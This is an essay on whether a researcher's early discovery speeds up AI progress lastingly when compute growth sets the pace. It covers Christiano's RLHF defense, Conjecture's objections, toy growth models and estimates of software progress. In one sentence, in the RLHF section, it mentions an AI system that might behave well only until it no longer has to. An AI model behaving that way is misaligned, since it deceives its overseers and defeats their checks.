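# Why head starts in AI research may wash out when compute sets the pace

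## The argument that an early idea changes only the order of discoveries

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved for two broad reasons. Companies have used more computation to train them, and researchers have found methods that get more out of each computation. Neither does much without the other. Since at least 2023, people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep such systems from causing serious harm, have argued about what happens when someone finds a method early but the supply of chips, data centers and money grows as it would have anyway. Either the whole field moves faster permanently, or it uses up the idea and goes back to waiting for chips.

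The question usually starts as a practical worry. A safety researcher finds a way to make AI systems follow instructions. Customers want such systems, so the method also makes AI more useful and more powerful, which people in the field call a capabilities spillover. Paul Christiano, who led early work of this kind at OpenAI, said in an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that getting a system to do what people want is simply one part of AI technology. If the researcher thinks that powerful AI is dangerous and that the world needs time to prepare, she will want to know how much sooner it will arrive because of her work.

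One argument is that a researcher who finds a method early does not speed up AI progress. Others would have found the method before long, and her discovery does not make chips arrive any sooner, so she has changed only the order in which the field makes its discoveries. This argument is comforting to anyone in her position, so it deserves close scrutiny.

### Terms

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run an AI system. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step on two numbers. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second deliver 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days.

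Software progress is the reduction over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. For example, it might halve the compute needed for a certain test score from 10^24 FLOP one year to 5 × 10^23 FLOP the next. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress. A run of 10^25 FLOP that uses methods twice as efficient as last year's has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, measured by last year's methods.

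A head start is the time between the discovery of a method and the date when somebody would otherwise have discovered it. If a laboratory finds a method in January that a rival would have found the following January, the head start is twelve months. A head start washes out when earlier milestones come sooner but later ones come when they would have anyway.

Suppose that training compute grows fourfold every year whatever anyone discovers, and that the new method doubles effective compute. The method is then worth six months of compute growth. During the twelve-month head start, each new model is as good as the one that would otherwise have come out six months later. After that, the rival would have had the method anyway, so the field has the same methods and chips as it would have had without the early discovery, and it builds the same models. A milestone due eight months after the discovery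 arrives up to six months early, but one due three years after it arrives on its original date.

This argument overlooks that, during those twelve months, the rival no longer has to look for the method and can look for something else. Whether the head start washes out depends a good deal on what the rival finds.

### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. What an AI system can do depends on methods and compute together, so that better methods without more compute soon stop helping.
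2. Chip plants, construction and funding determine how fast compute grows, and one new idea does not change their schedule.
3. Somebody else would have found the idea soon.
4. The time that others save goes to the next idea on a list that the whole field shares. The order of discoveries changes, and the total by any later date does not.

If all four premises hold, powerful AI arrives when it would have arrived anyway. Each premise is at least somewhat plausible. Each can also be partly true, and that matters more than whether any of them is entirely false.

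If the benefit of new ideas did not depend on compute, hardware would not limit progress. Each good idea would help immediately and add to the gains from earlier ones, so a researcher who brought the whole stream of ideas forward by a year would bring powerful AI forward by a year. The dependence is real, but it differs a lot from method to method. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, meaning that compute would have to grow by that factor to match its benefit. Multi-query attention, a later change that saves memory when a model runs, has a factor of one in training, or no gain. Methods whose gain grows with the size of the training run are called scale-dependent, and they fit the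 premise best. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites a projection in which the methods of 2017 to 2025 yield a gain of 21,400 times with the actual rise in compute, but only 155 times with compute held at 10^18 FLOP.

Still, 155 is far above one. The argument requires methods to stop improving soon after compute stops growing, and the estimates do not clearly show that. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a formula in which an unlimited supply of AI researchers, with compute fixed, speeds up software progress to at most about 30 times its present pace. The figure depends on an assumed value for how well researchers can substitute for compute, but a ceiling that high would allow much faster progress without more chips. The *Takeoff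 speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists diminishing returns, the need to retrain models from scratch and the cost of experiments as factors that could slow progress, but treats none of them as decisive.

The argument assumes that a single idea cannot speed up the hardware schedule. If a striking new idea persuades investors to build more data centers, it adds compute as well as efficiency, and the extra compute remains after rivals have caught up. Christiano's interview with Patel contains evidence on both sides. He said that new chip plants are slow to build and that very large data centers probably take years, which supports the assumption. He also said that if AI development paused, Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, probably could not keep making more of them, because its output depends on demand. If output falls when demand falls, it may well rise when demand grows, at least after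 a delay. The most prominent dispute about Christiano's own work, over whether the chatbot ChatGPT drew billions into the industry, is about this assumption.

The third premise, that others would have found the idea soon, determines the length of the head start. If nobody else would have found the method for ten years, every model built in that time is better than it would have been. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company's reply to Christiano, disputes this premise. It argues that markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure. Other researchers may therefore not see a method that its inventor finds obvious.

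That is a fair point about any particular method, but the premise requires only that somebody find the idea well before the milestone in question, which is a weaker condition than an efficient market. A three-year head start can disappear completely if powerful AI is fifteen years off. The premise, and so the argument, is weaker for more unusual ideas. Christiano made this distinction about his own work. He told Patel that he had pretty much expected his best-known method to happen at some point, so his work on it was "mostly a case of acceleration", whereas his later theoretical research was odd enough that it might never happen without him.

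The argument depends mostly on its last premise, about the common list, which people seldom state explicitly. Suppose a hundred equally productive teams are working down the list, and an outsider gives them an idea that would have taken one team a year to find. This saves the field one team-year of work, which a hundred teams do in under four days. So the head start on this one idea is up to a year, but the lasting gain to the field is about four days (more, if several teams would have pursued the same idea at once). That gain is small but above zero, and two different things could reduce it to zero.

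An early idea changes only the order of discoveries under either of two conditions. The first is that the finder would otherwise have found another idea on the same list, so the field has only swapped the order of two discoveries. This describes an engineer at a large AI company rather well, but it fits a safety researcher badly, because she would otherwise have worked on something outside the list and her idea adds to the total. The second is that later ideas don't help until the chips for them exist. In that case the teams reach the next item four days sooner but then have to wait for the chips, which cancels the gain. For a safety researcher, then, the claim that only the order changes depends heavily on the hardware.

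Conjecture raises a different objection, that early gains compound. Progress tends to follow an S-shaped curve that looks exponential until a line of research is exhausted, and a small push early on the curve has large effects later. Compounding explains how a head start could last, which contradicts the fourth premise, but it gives no reason for the head start to grow. If capability doubles every year and an idea doubles it today, the field is one year ahead today and still one year ahead in 2040, even though the gap in capability widens. The objection also applies only if progress builds on earlier progress. Growth that comes from chips arriving on a timetable does not compound in this way.

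### Christiano's defense of his work on RLHF

Much of the argument goes back to Christiano's defense, published in early 2023, of his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version of this method, people look at several answers from a model and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns from these marks to predict which answers people will like. Training then adjusts the first model to give more of the answers that the second scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

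His motive had been safety. He thought the simplest workable plan for controlling AI was to train a system on people's evaluations of what it does. He also expected problems with this plan, because people cannot always tell whether an action is good, and because a system might behave well only until it no longer had to. Most researchers he spoke to before 2017 were not interested in those problems. They thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical in the first place. So he set out to show that it worked, to get people started on the harder problems.

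Critics replied that Christiano had made AI more profitable and so brought the danger closer. He answered that RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model trains on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. As such methods became more commercially valuable, he argued, it became more certain that somebody would do RLHF anyway. He also offered a rule of thumb, which Conjecture quotes, that incidental progress from safety research "is a small part of total progress". He reasoned that safety researchers are few, are not trying to speed things up, and work in a field where each extra person adds less than the one before. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn the rule.

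This seems right as a rule about averages, but it is less convincing as a defense of RLHF in particular. A head count is a poor measure of spillovers if most safety papers add nothing to capability and a few add a great deal. RLHF is a natural candidate for one of those few, because it went into the best-known AI product in the world. Its defense therefore depends on the specific part of his answer, which rests on how close the substitutes were.

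Long after publication, Christiano added a footnote with estimates that he called wild guesses. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 probably put him among the hundred people who had most accelerated AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and perhaps shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days.

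The two guesses are consistent. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, so roughly all the time saved from 2017 to 2020 carries over to the arrival of powerful AI, with no visible deduction for washing out. His estimate is small because his share of the field's progress was small, and it doesn't depend on a fixed supply of chips. In his defense, he does recognize that gains now can mean slower progress later, since he says that holding RLHF back would create an overhang, a store of unused capability that people would later draw on quickly. But the four-premise argument goes further by adding a hardware claim to his point about replaceable ideas, and that claim could reduce the few days saved to none.

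### Losing most of the gain, or all of it

The argument has a weak form, that most of a head start's effect on later dates disappears, and a strong form, that all of it does. People easily confuse the two in conversation, because a lasting effect of a few days seems much the same as none to someone deciding whether to publish a paper.

The strong form of the argument holds that an early idea doesn't speed up the field at all, and the weak form holds that it does so only slightly. The difference matters when many people make the same decision. Conjecture warned that if every safety researcher excused small accelerations, the accelerations would quickly add up. This warning doesn't affect the strong form, which says there are no accelerations to add, but it is a serious objection to the weak form. A hundred people who each sped up the field by 0.3 percent over four years would together have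 brought it forward by more than a year. The true total is surely smaller, because few safety researchers have affected AI progress as much as Christiano, but somebody ought to work it out.

The strong form also needs much stronger evidence, because it holds only if the hardware schedule does not move at all and no idea is useful before the chips it needs arrive. The weak form needs these conditions to be only roughly true. Christiano's own guesses match the weak form or fall a little short of it. Besides the estimate of a few days in the footnote, he told Patel that faster progress afterwards would make up perhaps half to two thirds of a one-year slowdown, leaving a delay of a third to a half of a year. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) considers the use of AI systems to do AI research, a much larger push than one early idea, and similarly concludes that limits on compute could dampen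 the acceleration but that at least some speed-up seems plausible.

Even the strong form of the argument applies only to milestones reached after the head start ends. In the invented case above, models were better for a full year before the rival's date. If the dangerous threshold falls within that year, the early method brings it forward, even though the effect would have disappeared by the following spring. A researcher who expects powerful AI in twenty years can therefore rely on the argument much more than one who expects it in two.

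## Simple models of when an early idea stops mattering

Some arithmetic on one invented idea shows how much depends on what people do with the time that an early method saves them.

Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows 4× a year, and software progress makes each unit of compute 3× as useful every year. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12× a year, or about 1.08 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with 0.60 from compute and 0.48 from software.

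Now someone finds an idea that doubles effective compute on top of this trend, 12 months before anyone else would have. A doubling is a factor of 10^0.30, which the field ordinarily gains in 0.30 / 1.08 = 0.28 years, or 3.3 months. The same doubling was worth six months when only compute was growing, because any given gain is worth less time when the trend is faster.

These growth rates are close to published ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown 4 to 5× a year since 2010. The software estimates it lists are 3× a year for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and 3.5× or 10× for all stages together. At 10× a year, the doubling would be worth only 2.3 months. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, cites studies in which the compute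 needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. With a 16-month halving time, the doubling would be worth 4.4 months.

The benefit also starts quickly. In GATE, better software raises the output of every installed chip, whereas a better chip design helps only with chips bought afterwards. The example leaves out the months of training, and including them would push all the dates back by about the same amount.

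### Four cases

The table gives the month in which four milestones arrive, counting from the early discovery, under four assumptions about the finders and the idea.

| Original month | Case A: others find the idea in month 12 | Case B: the finders would have found an equal idea | Case C: the finders stay one idea ahead | Case D: the idea is worth only 1.2× today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.1 |
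| 8 | 4.7 | 8 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 14.7 | 18 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 56.7 | 60 |

In Case A, others find the idea on the original date. For 12 months the field has twice the effective compute it would have had, so a milestone due in month 8 arrives in month 4.7. A milestone due in month 2 needs less than a doubling of effective compute, so it arrives immediately. From month 12, the head start has no effect.

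The finders in Case A did have an effect, because they brought forward the milestones inside the window. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's defense of his work, a critic argued that if others would have developed the method anyway, his work must have been neutral. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering. In Case A, his reply applies to the milestones inside the window but not to the later ones.

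In Case B, the finders would otherwise have found a different idea, also worth 2×, in the same time. The field would then have had that idea from month 0 and this one from month 12. Instead, it has this one from month 0 and the other from month 12, so every milestone arrives when it would have anyway, even within the 12-month window.

The head start cancels out only if the early idea and the one passed over for it are worth the same. If the neglected idea was worth only 1.5×, milestones in the window come 1.4 months sooner. Somebody also has to pick up the neglected idea by month 12. Otherwise the field is a factor of two behind from then on, and milestones come 3.3 months late until somebody finds it. Finding an idea early can therefore slow the field down for a while if it draws good people away from something else.

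In Case C the finders' effort adds to the field's total, as it might if one of them were a safety researcher who would otherwise have done something unrelated to capabilities. By month 12, when the others would have caught up, she and her colleagues have a second idea worth 2× that nobody else would have had yet. They do the same the next year. The field stays one doubling ahead of where it would have been, so even the milestone due in month 60 comes 3.3 months early.

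To bring forward a milestone five years away, the finders have to stay one idea ahead for all five years. If they stop after the first idea and the others make no use of the time they saved, Case C becomes Case A in month 12. But if nobody else would ever have found their ideas, each one extends the lead by up to 3.3 months.

In Case D the idea is worth only 1.2× at the scale of today's training runs. Since 1.2 is 10^0.08, the gain is 0.08 / 1.08 = 0.07 years, or a little under a month. If the method depends on scale, the idea might become worth 2× once training runs are ten times larger. But training runs that grow 4× a year take 20 months to grow tenfold, and by then the others have had the idea for eight months, so the early discovery never brings the full doubling forward.

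Case D weakens many loose claims about head starts, because people usually judge a method by how useful it is now, after years of scaling, rather than how useful it was when it was discovered. GATE does not capture this change in usefulness. Epoch AI acknowledges that its framework reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and misses how improvements vary with scale. The evidence for that variation comes mostly from controlled experiments.

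### Researchers and experiments

The cases don't settle whether the rival who would have found the idea in month 12 finds another idea in the time she saves. That depends on what she needs besides time.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat AI research as a product of two inputs, the work of researchers and the compute for experiments. They combine the two into one quantity of research effort:

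F = (γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is experiment compute, L is the number of researchers and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace the other. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and more of one helps little without more of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

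Either could be true of AI research. Whitfill and Wu note that more researchers could make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments more carefully or running small ones before large ones. But someone eventually has to test the idea, and the test may need a lot of compute.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and start at one unit each, and researchers are added without adding compute. At σ = 0.2, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −4. With twice the researchers, the formula averages 1 and 2^−4, which gives 0.53, and 0.53^(−1/4) is 1.17, so research effort rises by 17 percent. The same steps give the rest of the table.

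| Elasticity σ | 2× researchers | 4× researchers | 10× researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (complements) | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 5 (substitutes) | 1.48 | 2.40 | 5.05 | no limit |

A second doubling of researchers, from two to four times the original number, adds about 1 percent to research effort when researchers and compute are strong complements, and 62 percent when they are good substitutes. With strong complements, the laboratory already has too few chips to keep all its researchers busy.

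Forethought's ceiling of about 30 times the present pace comes from the same kind of formula, with σ at about 0.83, which gives a limit of 32 when the weights are equal. Fixed compute sets a limit whenever σ is below 1, but that limit could be 19 percent above present research effort or 30 times present research effort, so knowing that research needs compute isn't enough to tell how high the limit is.

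Progress also rises less than proportionally with research effort, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this "stepping on toes" and models it by raising research effort to a power λ below 1. If λ is 0.5, the first doubling of researchers speeds up progress by 8 percent at σ = 0.2 and by 22 percent at σ = 5.

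If the rival is waiting for compute, her spare months help her little, and the field moves closer to Case A. If researchers can substitute for compute, she finds her next idea sooner and some of the head start remains.

But searching for the idea herself would have used her chips as well as her time. If the finders publish convincing experiments with the idea, they save her both inputs, and in this formula doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is. If they publish only a suggestion, she still needs chips to test it. The strength of complementarity therefore matters most for ideas published without convincing experiments.

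The idea may also reduce the compute her next experiments need. A method that doubles efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many small experiments on the same chips. But Whitfill and Wu point out that this does not help when experiments have to be near the size of the largest model. The largest model grows by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simple way to find out whether researchers and compute are complements or substitutes at AI companies: ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling either input alone would add about 17 percent and doubling both would add 100 percent, the inputs are strong complements. If doubling either alone would add about 50 percent, they are substitutes. Attempts to estimate σ, the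 elasticity of substitution, from company data have so far produced 2.58 under one specification and about zero under another, so the question remains open.

### How a lasting idea fades anyway

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what happens if experiment compute is the only input to software progress that matters. They call this assumption contestable. Their equation for software progress is

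dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

where A is the factor by which software multiplies training compute, E is experiment compute, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. After a while software settles into growing at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of the approach to that path "on the order of months", because compute is growing so fast.

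The lead from an early idea fades even if nobody else would ever have found the idea. Finding it raises A, which makes the remaining ideas harder to find, so software grows more slowly until it is back near the path that compute allows.

In the worked example, experiment compute grows 4× a year, λ = 1, and β = 1.26, so software improves 3× a year. On the day it is discovered, the idea brings milestones forward by 3.3 months. That gain shrinks to 1.1 months after one year, ten days after two years, and two or three days after three years.

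Put more simply, an early idea saves the field a fixed amount of research. A year later, the field has four times the experiment compute and can do that research in a quarter of the time.

Case C therefore requires more than an idea that others would have missed. Either the finders must keep supplying ideas, or their idea must not make later ideas harder for the rest of the field to find. The equation rules out the second possibility by assumption, since any rise in A makes every later idea harder to find, whatever caused the rise. That assumption seems reasonable for a trick that another laboratory could have found by tuning the same kind of model, but less so for an idea from a line of research that nobody else was pursuing. Such an idea leaves the others' easy discoveries still to be made, so the field could remain a factor of two ahead.

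An early idea's effect fades more slowly when the model includes researchers as well as compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues combine experiment compute and staff with σ equal to 1. They use an estimate that gives researchers about two thirds of the weight, and they put OpenAI's staff growth at 1.6× a year. With those numbers, and λ still at 1, the half-life lengthens from six months to about eleven, because staff grows more slowly than compute. More duplication of effort, meaning a lower λ, would lengthen both half-lives, and a λ of 0.5 would double them.

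### Christiano's half year

In a 2023 reply to Conjecture, Christiano called it very plausible that making AI look one year better now would bring the overall timeline forward by half a year. This estimate of how much a head start fades does not come from an equation.

His reason is that several other processes drive progress, and each takes time. Investors scale up spending gradually, chips improve, people train to enter the field, other kinds of AI research advance, and companies build products. More impressive AI can speed up all of these, but by less than a year.

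To illustrate this, he imagined that somebody had built GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2010. He thought the world might then have reached the AI of early 2023 by about 2018. The ten-year head start would have shrunk to five, because the field would already have used up the easy improvements and moved on to bigger, more expensive training runs.

Christiano's estimate falls between Case A, where nothing would remain after the window, and Case C, where the whole year would remain. Applied to the idea worth 2×, it would leave about 1.7 of the 3.3 months. But he did not mean it to apply equally to every kind of research. He thought progress would catch up particularly quickly where it had been held back only because nobody had thought of an idea like RLHF or prompting a model to reason step by step, since such ideas are fairly obvious and have no long lead times. His estimate of half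 is therefore too high for methods of that sort.

Christiano's figure is also a judgment, and he offered no data for it. Its main advantage over the equations is that it covers investment and training people, which they leave out or treat as given. The effect of an early success on investment is the factor most likely to push the figure above a half. He also thought that a year close to the arrival of dangerous systems is worth more than a year now, so losing a year now and getting half a year back later could break even, but that is a separate argument about value.

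### Whether small early gains compound

Conjecture objected that early gains compound, and illustrated this with a graph of two rising curves. One started slightly higher and reached the level of a lethal AI system much sooner.

Rohin Shah, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind, answered that the gap on the graph was large. On the default curve, that much extra progress would take a third to a half of the time left until catastrophe. To have an effect of that size, a researcher would need something like a way to get GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's compute.

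He then argued more generally that if capability grows at a rate proportional to its current level, an early gain brings a milestone forward only by the time the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain.

Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to illustrate compounding, and gave an example in money. A discovery that brings in $2 billion of investment today, compounding at 20 percent a year, is worth far more than $2 billion ten years later. It would indeed be worth $12.4 billion. But suppose the field would otherwise have had $10 billion today, growing at the same rate. The discovery raises that to $12 billion, which the field would have reached a year later anyway. After ten years it has $74.3 billion instead of $61.9 billion, and without the discovery it would have reached $74.3 billion in year eleven. The dollar gap has grown sixfold, but the lead is still one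 year.

Shah was right about this, and the point also holds for growth that isn't exponential. Whenever the pace of progress depends only on how far the field has come, a one-off gain brings every later milestone forward by the time that gain would otherwise have taken. This is true even if growth is speeding up, and compounding alone never brings the milestones forward by more. When an outside schedule also drives progress, as growing compute does in Whitfill and colleagues' equation, the milestones move forward by less.

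Part of Conjecture's worry holds up. If progress was slower in the past, or will be faster later, the same doubling saves more time early on than late. An idea worth 2× that arrives when the field is improving 2× a year brings later milestones forward by up to a year. If the field is improving 12× a year, the same idea brings them forward by up to 3.3 months. That is a reason to take early work seriously, but the size of the effect is still the time skipped, which one can estimate directly.

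The outside schedule could also stop setting the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI systems would improve AI research enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in researchers or compute. If that happened, head starts would stop fading as described above, because the field would no longer depend on growing inputs to find new ideas. By their rough calculation, the threshold is a 15 percent rise in research productivity for each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. They estimate that the rise has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, and that it has been increasing lately.

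## What records of past models say about software and compute

The estimate that software progresses 3× a year comes from people who collected data on past AI models and tried to work out how much of the improvement compute could explain. Others, using similar methods on different data, got 6×, 10× and even 60×. Whether head starts wash out depends partly on which estimate is right. If software progress is slow, most of the growth in effective compute comes from chips, and a fixed supply of chips largely determines when each milestone arrives. If it is fast, methods and data contribute more than chips do, and it is harder to believe that chips set the pace.

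### Two ways to measure software progress

The more direct method picks a level of capability and tracks the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition, using AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, as their standard. They rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI, writing about its own study of a hundred vision models, puts their result at a doubling of effective compute every 16 months, or about 1.7× a year.

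The alternative is to fit a formula to many models at once, with capability depending on both compute and release date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured capability by loss, a number that rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word of a text. The texts were Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. In simplified form, the formula is

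L = A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each word of text count for more with every passing year, and looked for the yearly increase that best matched the data. That increase is their estimate of software progress.

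By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7× improvement a year (1.8× to 6.3×), which people usually round to 3×. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. Pooling the ten that fitted best hardly changed the middle estimate, but it widened the interval to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 1.6× to 256× a year.

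The paper's best-known number, a 22,000-fold gain from software, comes from extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023. The paper warns that its data never show a gain of even 10,000-fold. Nobody in 2014 trained a model large enough to make the comparison.

Predicting Wikipedia is a long way from writing software or solving mathematics problems, so a newer estimate starts from tests of what models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores that 179 models had earned on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capability number C for each model. They then wrote

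C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from compute alone, and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. To find k, they used three generations of Llama, Meta's openly released models. Within a generation the models share a training recipe and differ in size, so compute should explain the differences between them.

The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which implies software progress of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4×, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20×. The intervals together run from 1× to 50×. Using the models that had the highest b at each date instead gives 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×. This spread is not surprising, because k is estimated from only twelve models.

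### Catching up and moving the frontier

Tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed capability level shows how quickly people can repeat existing results with less compute. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier, which is the improvement that better methods would bring to the most capable models for a given amount of compute.

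Catching up is often easier than leading. A company can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of the language model BERT with 3 percent of BERT's training compute, though distillation doesn't help anyone build a model better than the larger one. Followers also know that the goal is reachable, and sometimes how the leader reached it. However, extra compute may bring quickly diminishing returns at the frontier, which would make better methods worth more there.

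Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score (5, 10, 15 and so on), he drew a line through the models that set a new record between 2023 and 2025 for the least compute used to reach it. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the score levels he trusted more put the fall at 57× a year. After including other evidence, he estimates 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

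The individual lines vary widely, from a 2× yearly fall in compute at a score of 50 to a 30,000× fall at 45. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected in the comments on Scher's post that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. He said their developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make whoever came next look very efficient. Scher removed both models and got 44× instead of 57×, with the median still at 16×. Shah conceded he had been wrong about the cause but still thought a method with such scattered results was unreliable.

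Scher and Shah disagreed more about the method than about the forecast. Scher predicted that by late September 2026 someone would match a particular DeepSeek model using one-twentieth of its training compute. Shah, taking Scher's data at face value, predicted about one-thirteenth.

The frontier rate is the one to use for head starts, because it determines when the next milestone arrives. The catch-up rate affects how long a laboratory keeps its lead over rivals. Using the 60× catch-up rate to estimate when powerful AI will arrive would make any single idea look almost worthless, because that rate reflects copying more than discovery.

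### The split as arithmetic

Anson Ho, a lead author of both papers, reviewed the literature for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess is that software progress, including all stages of training, is about 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. He added that his estimate might change from day to day.

Software's share is the fraction of total growth, measured in orders of magnitude, that comes from software. If software improves 3× a year and compute grows 5× a year, they add 0.48 and 0.70 orders of magnitude, so software's share is 0.48 / 1.18, or 41 percent. The table repeats this calculation for other estimates and shows how much time an idea worth 2× would save at each estimated pace.

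| Software progress a year | Where the figure comes from | Software's share of growth | Time saved by a 2× idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Anson Ho, low end | 30% | 3.6 months |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 41% | 3.1 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 53% | 2.4 months |
| 10× | Anson Ho, best guess | 59% | 2.1 months |
| 50× | Anson Ho, high end | 71% | 1.5 months |

The best guess is that software contributes more than hardware, which would be a real problem for the premise that hardware sets the pace if the two contributions were independent. Assuming they are, Ho and colleagues (2025) calculate that capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed, more than half the present rate of 0.55. But their formula assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, and they say they had too little data to test this.

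Software's share of progress also depends on how progress is measured. Ho and colleagues (2024) attributed a little over 40 percent of the growth in effective compute to software. When they divided up the fall in loss instead, software's share ranged from 5 to 40 percent, depending on which two models they compared. So "software was half of progress" is imprecise even when the underlying numbers are right.

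### Where the estimates can go wrong

Estimates from the fixed-level method depend heavily on the level chosen. An easy level makes software look unimportant because old models can reach it with modestly more compute, while a hard one makes software look like nearly everything because an old model might not reach it with any amount. Epoch AI's vision study found that this choice could change the estimate about tenfold. The problem is milder for language models. In Ho and colleagues' 2024 data, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM fell 1.7× a year and the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 4.1× a year, although both models date from 2019.

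Companies often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to guess it. Errors in these guesses do not average out in the fixed-level method, because it always picks the model with the least compute, and that may be a model whose compute was guessed too low. An early version of Scher's analysis found a 200× improvement a year, before he discovered mistakes in the database entries for a couple of small models. Anson Ho gives a more absurd example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, it would be a 240-million-fold improvement.

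The statistical method has a less obvious problem. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 formula treats all laboratories as having equally good methods in any given year, which is plainly untrue. If laboratories with better methods feel less need for huge datasets, the largest datasets in the records would tend to belong to laboratories with worse methods, and their models would perform poorly for their size. An analyst would then underestimate the effect of scale, attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time, and so overestimate the speed of software progress. If laboratories with better methods tend to use larger datasets instead, the estimate would be too low.

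Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45 percent a year. A correlation of −0.5 between method quality and dataset size made the rate look like 93 percent, and a correlation of +0.5 made it look like 16.5 percent.

He also had a clue about which case applies. The exponent on training data (β in the formula above) is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. Since their method divides by this exponent, an exponent nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too large. Correcting the whole estimate would turn 3× a year into 1.13× and cut software's share from 41 percent to 7 percent.

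Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and it probably goes too far. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and attributed it to the range of model sizes in their data. Anson Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper, but he also points to cases that are hard to explain with a rate of 1.13×. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a rate of 2× to 5× a year. The 2025 estimate also avoids the bias in the exponent, because it measures the effect of compute among models with the same recipe, but it depends on very few models.

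The records are weakest on post-training, the further training that turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions or reasons at length. The 2024 estimate deliberately leaves it out. Other estimates capture some of its benefits but little of the compute it uses, which companies rarely publish. Software progress looks slower than it is when the benefits are left out, and faster when the compute is.

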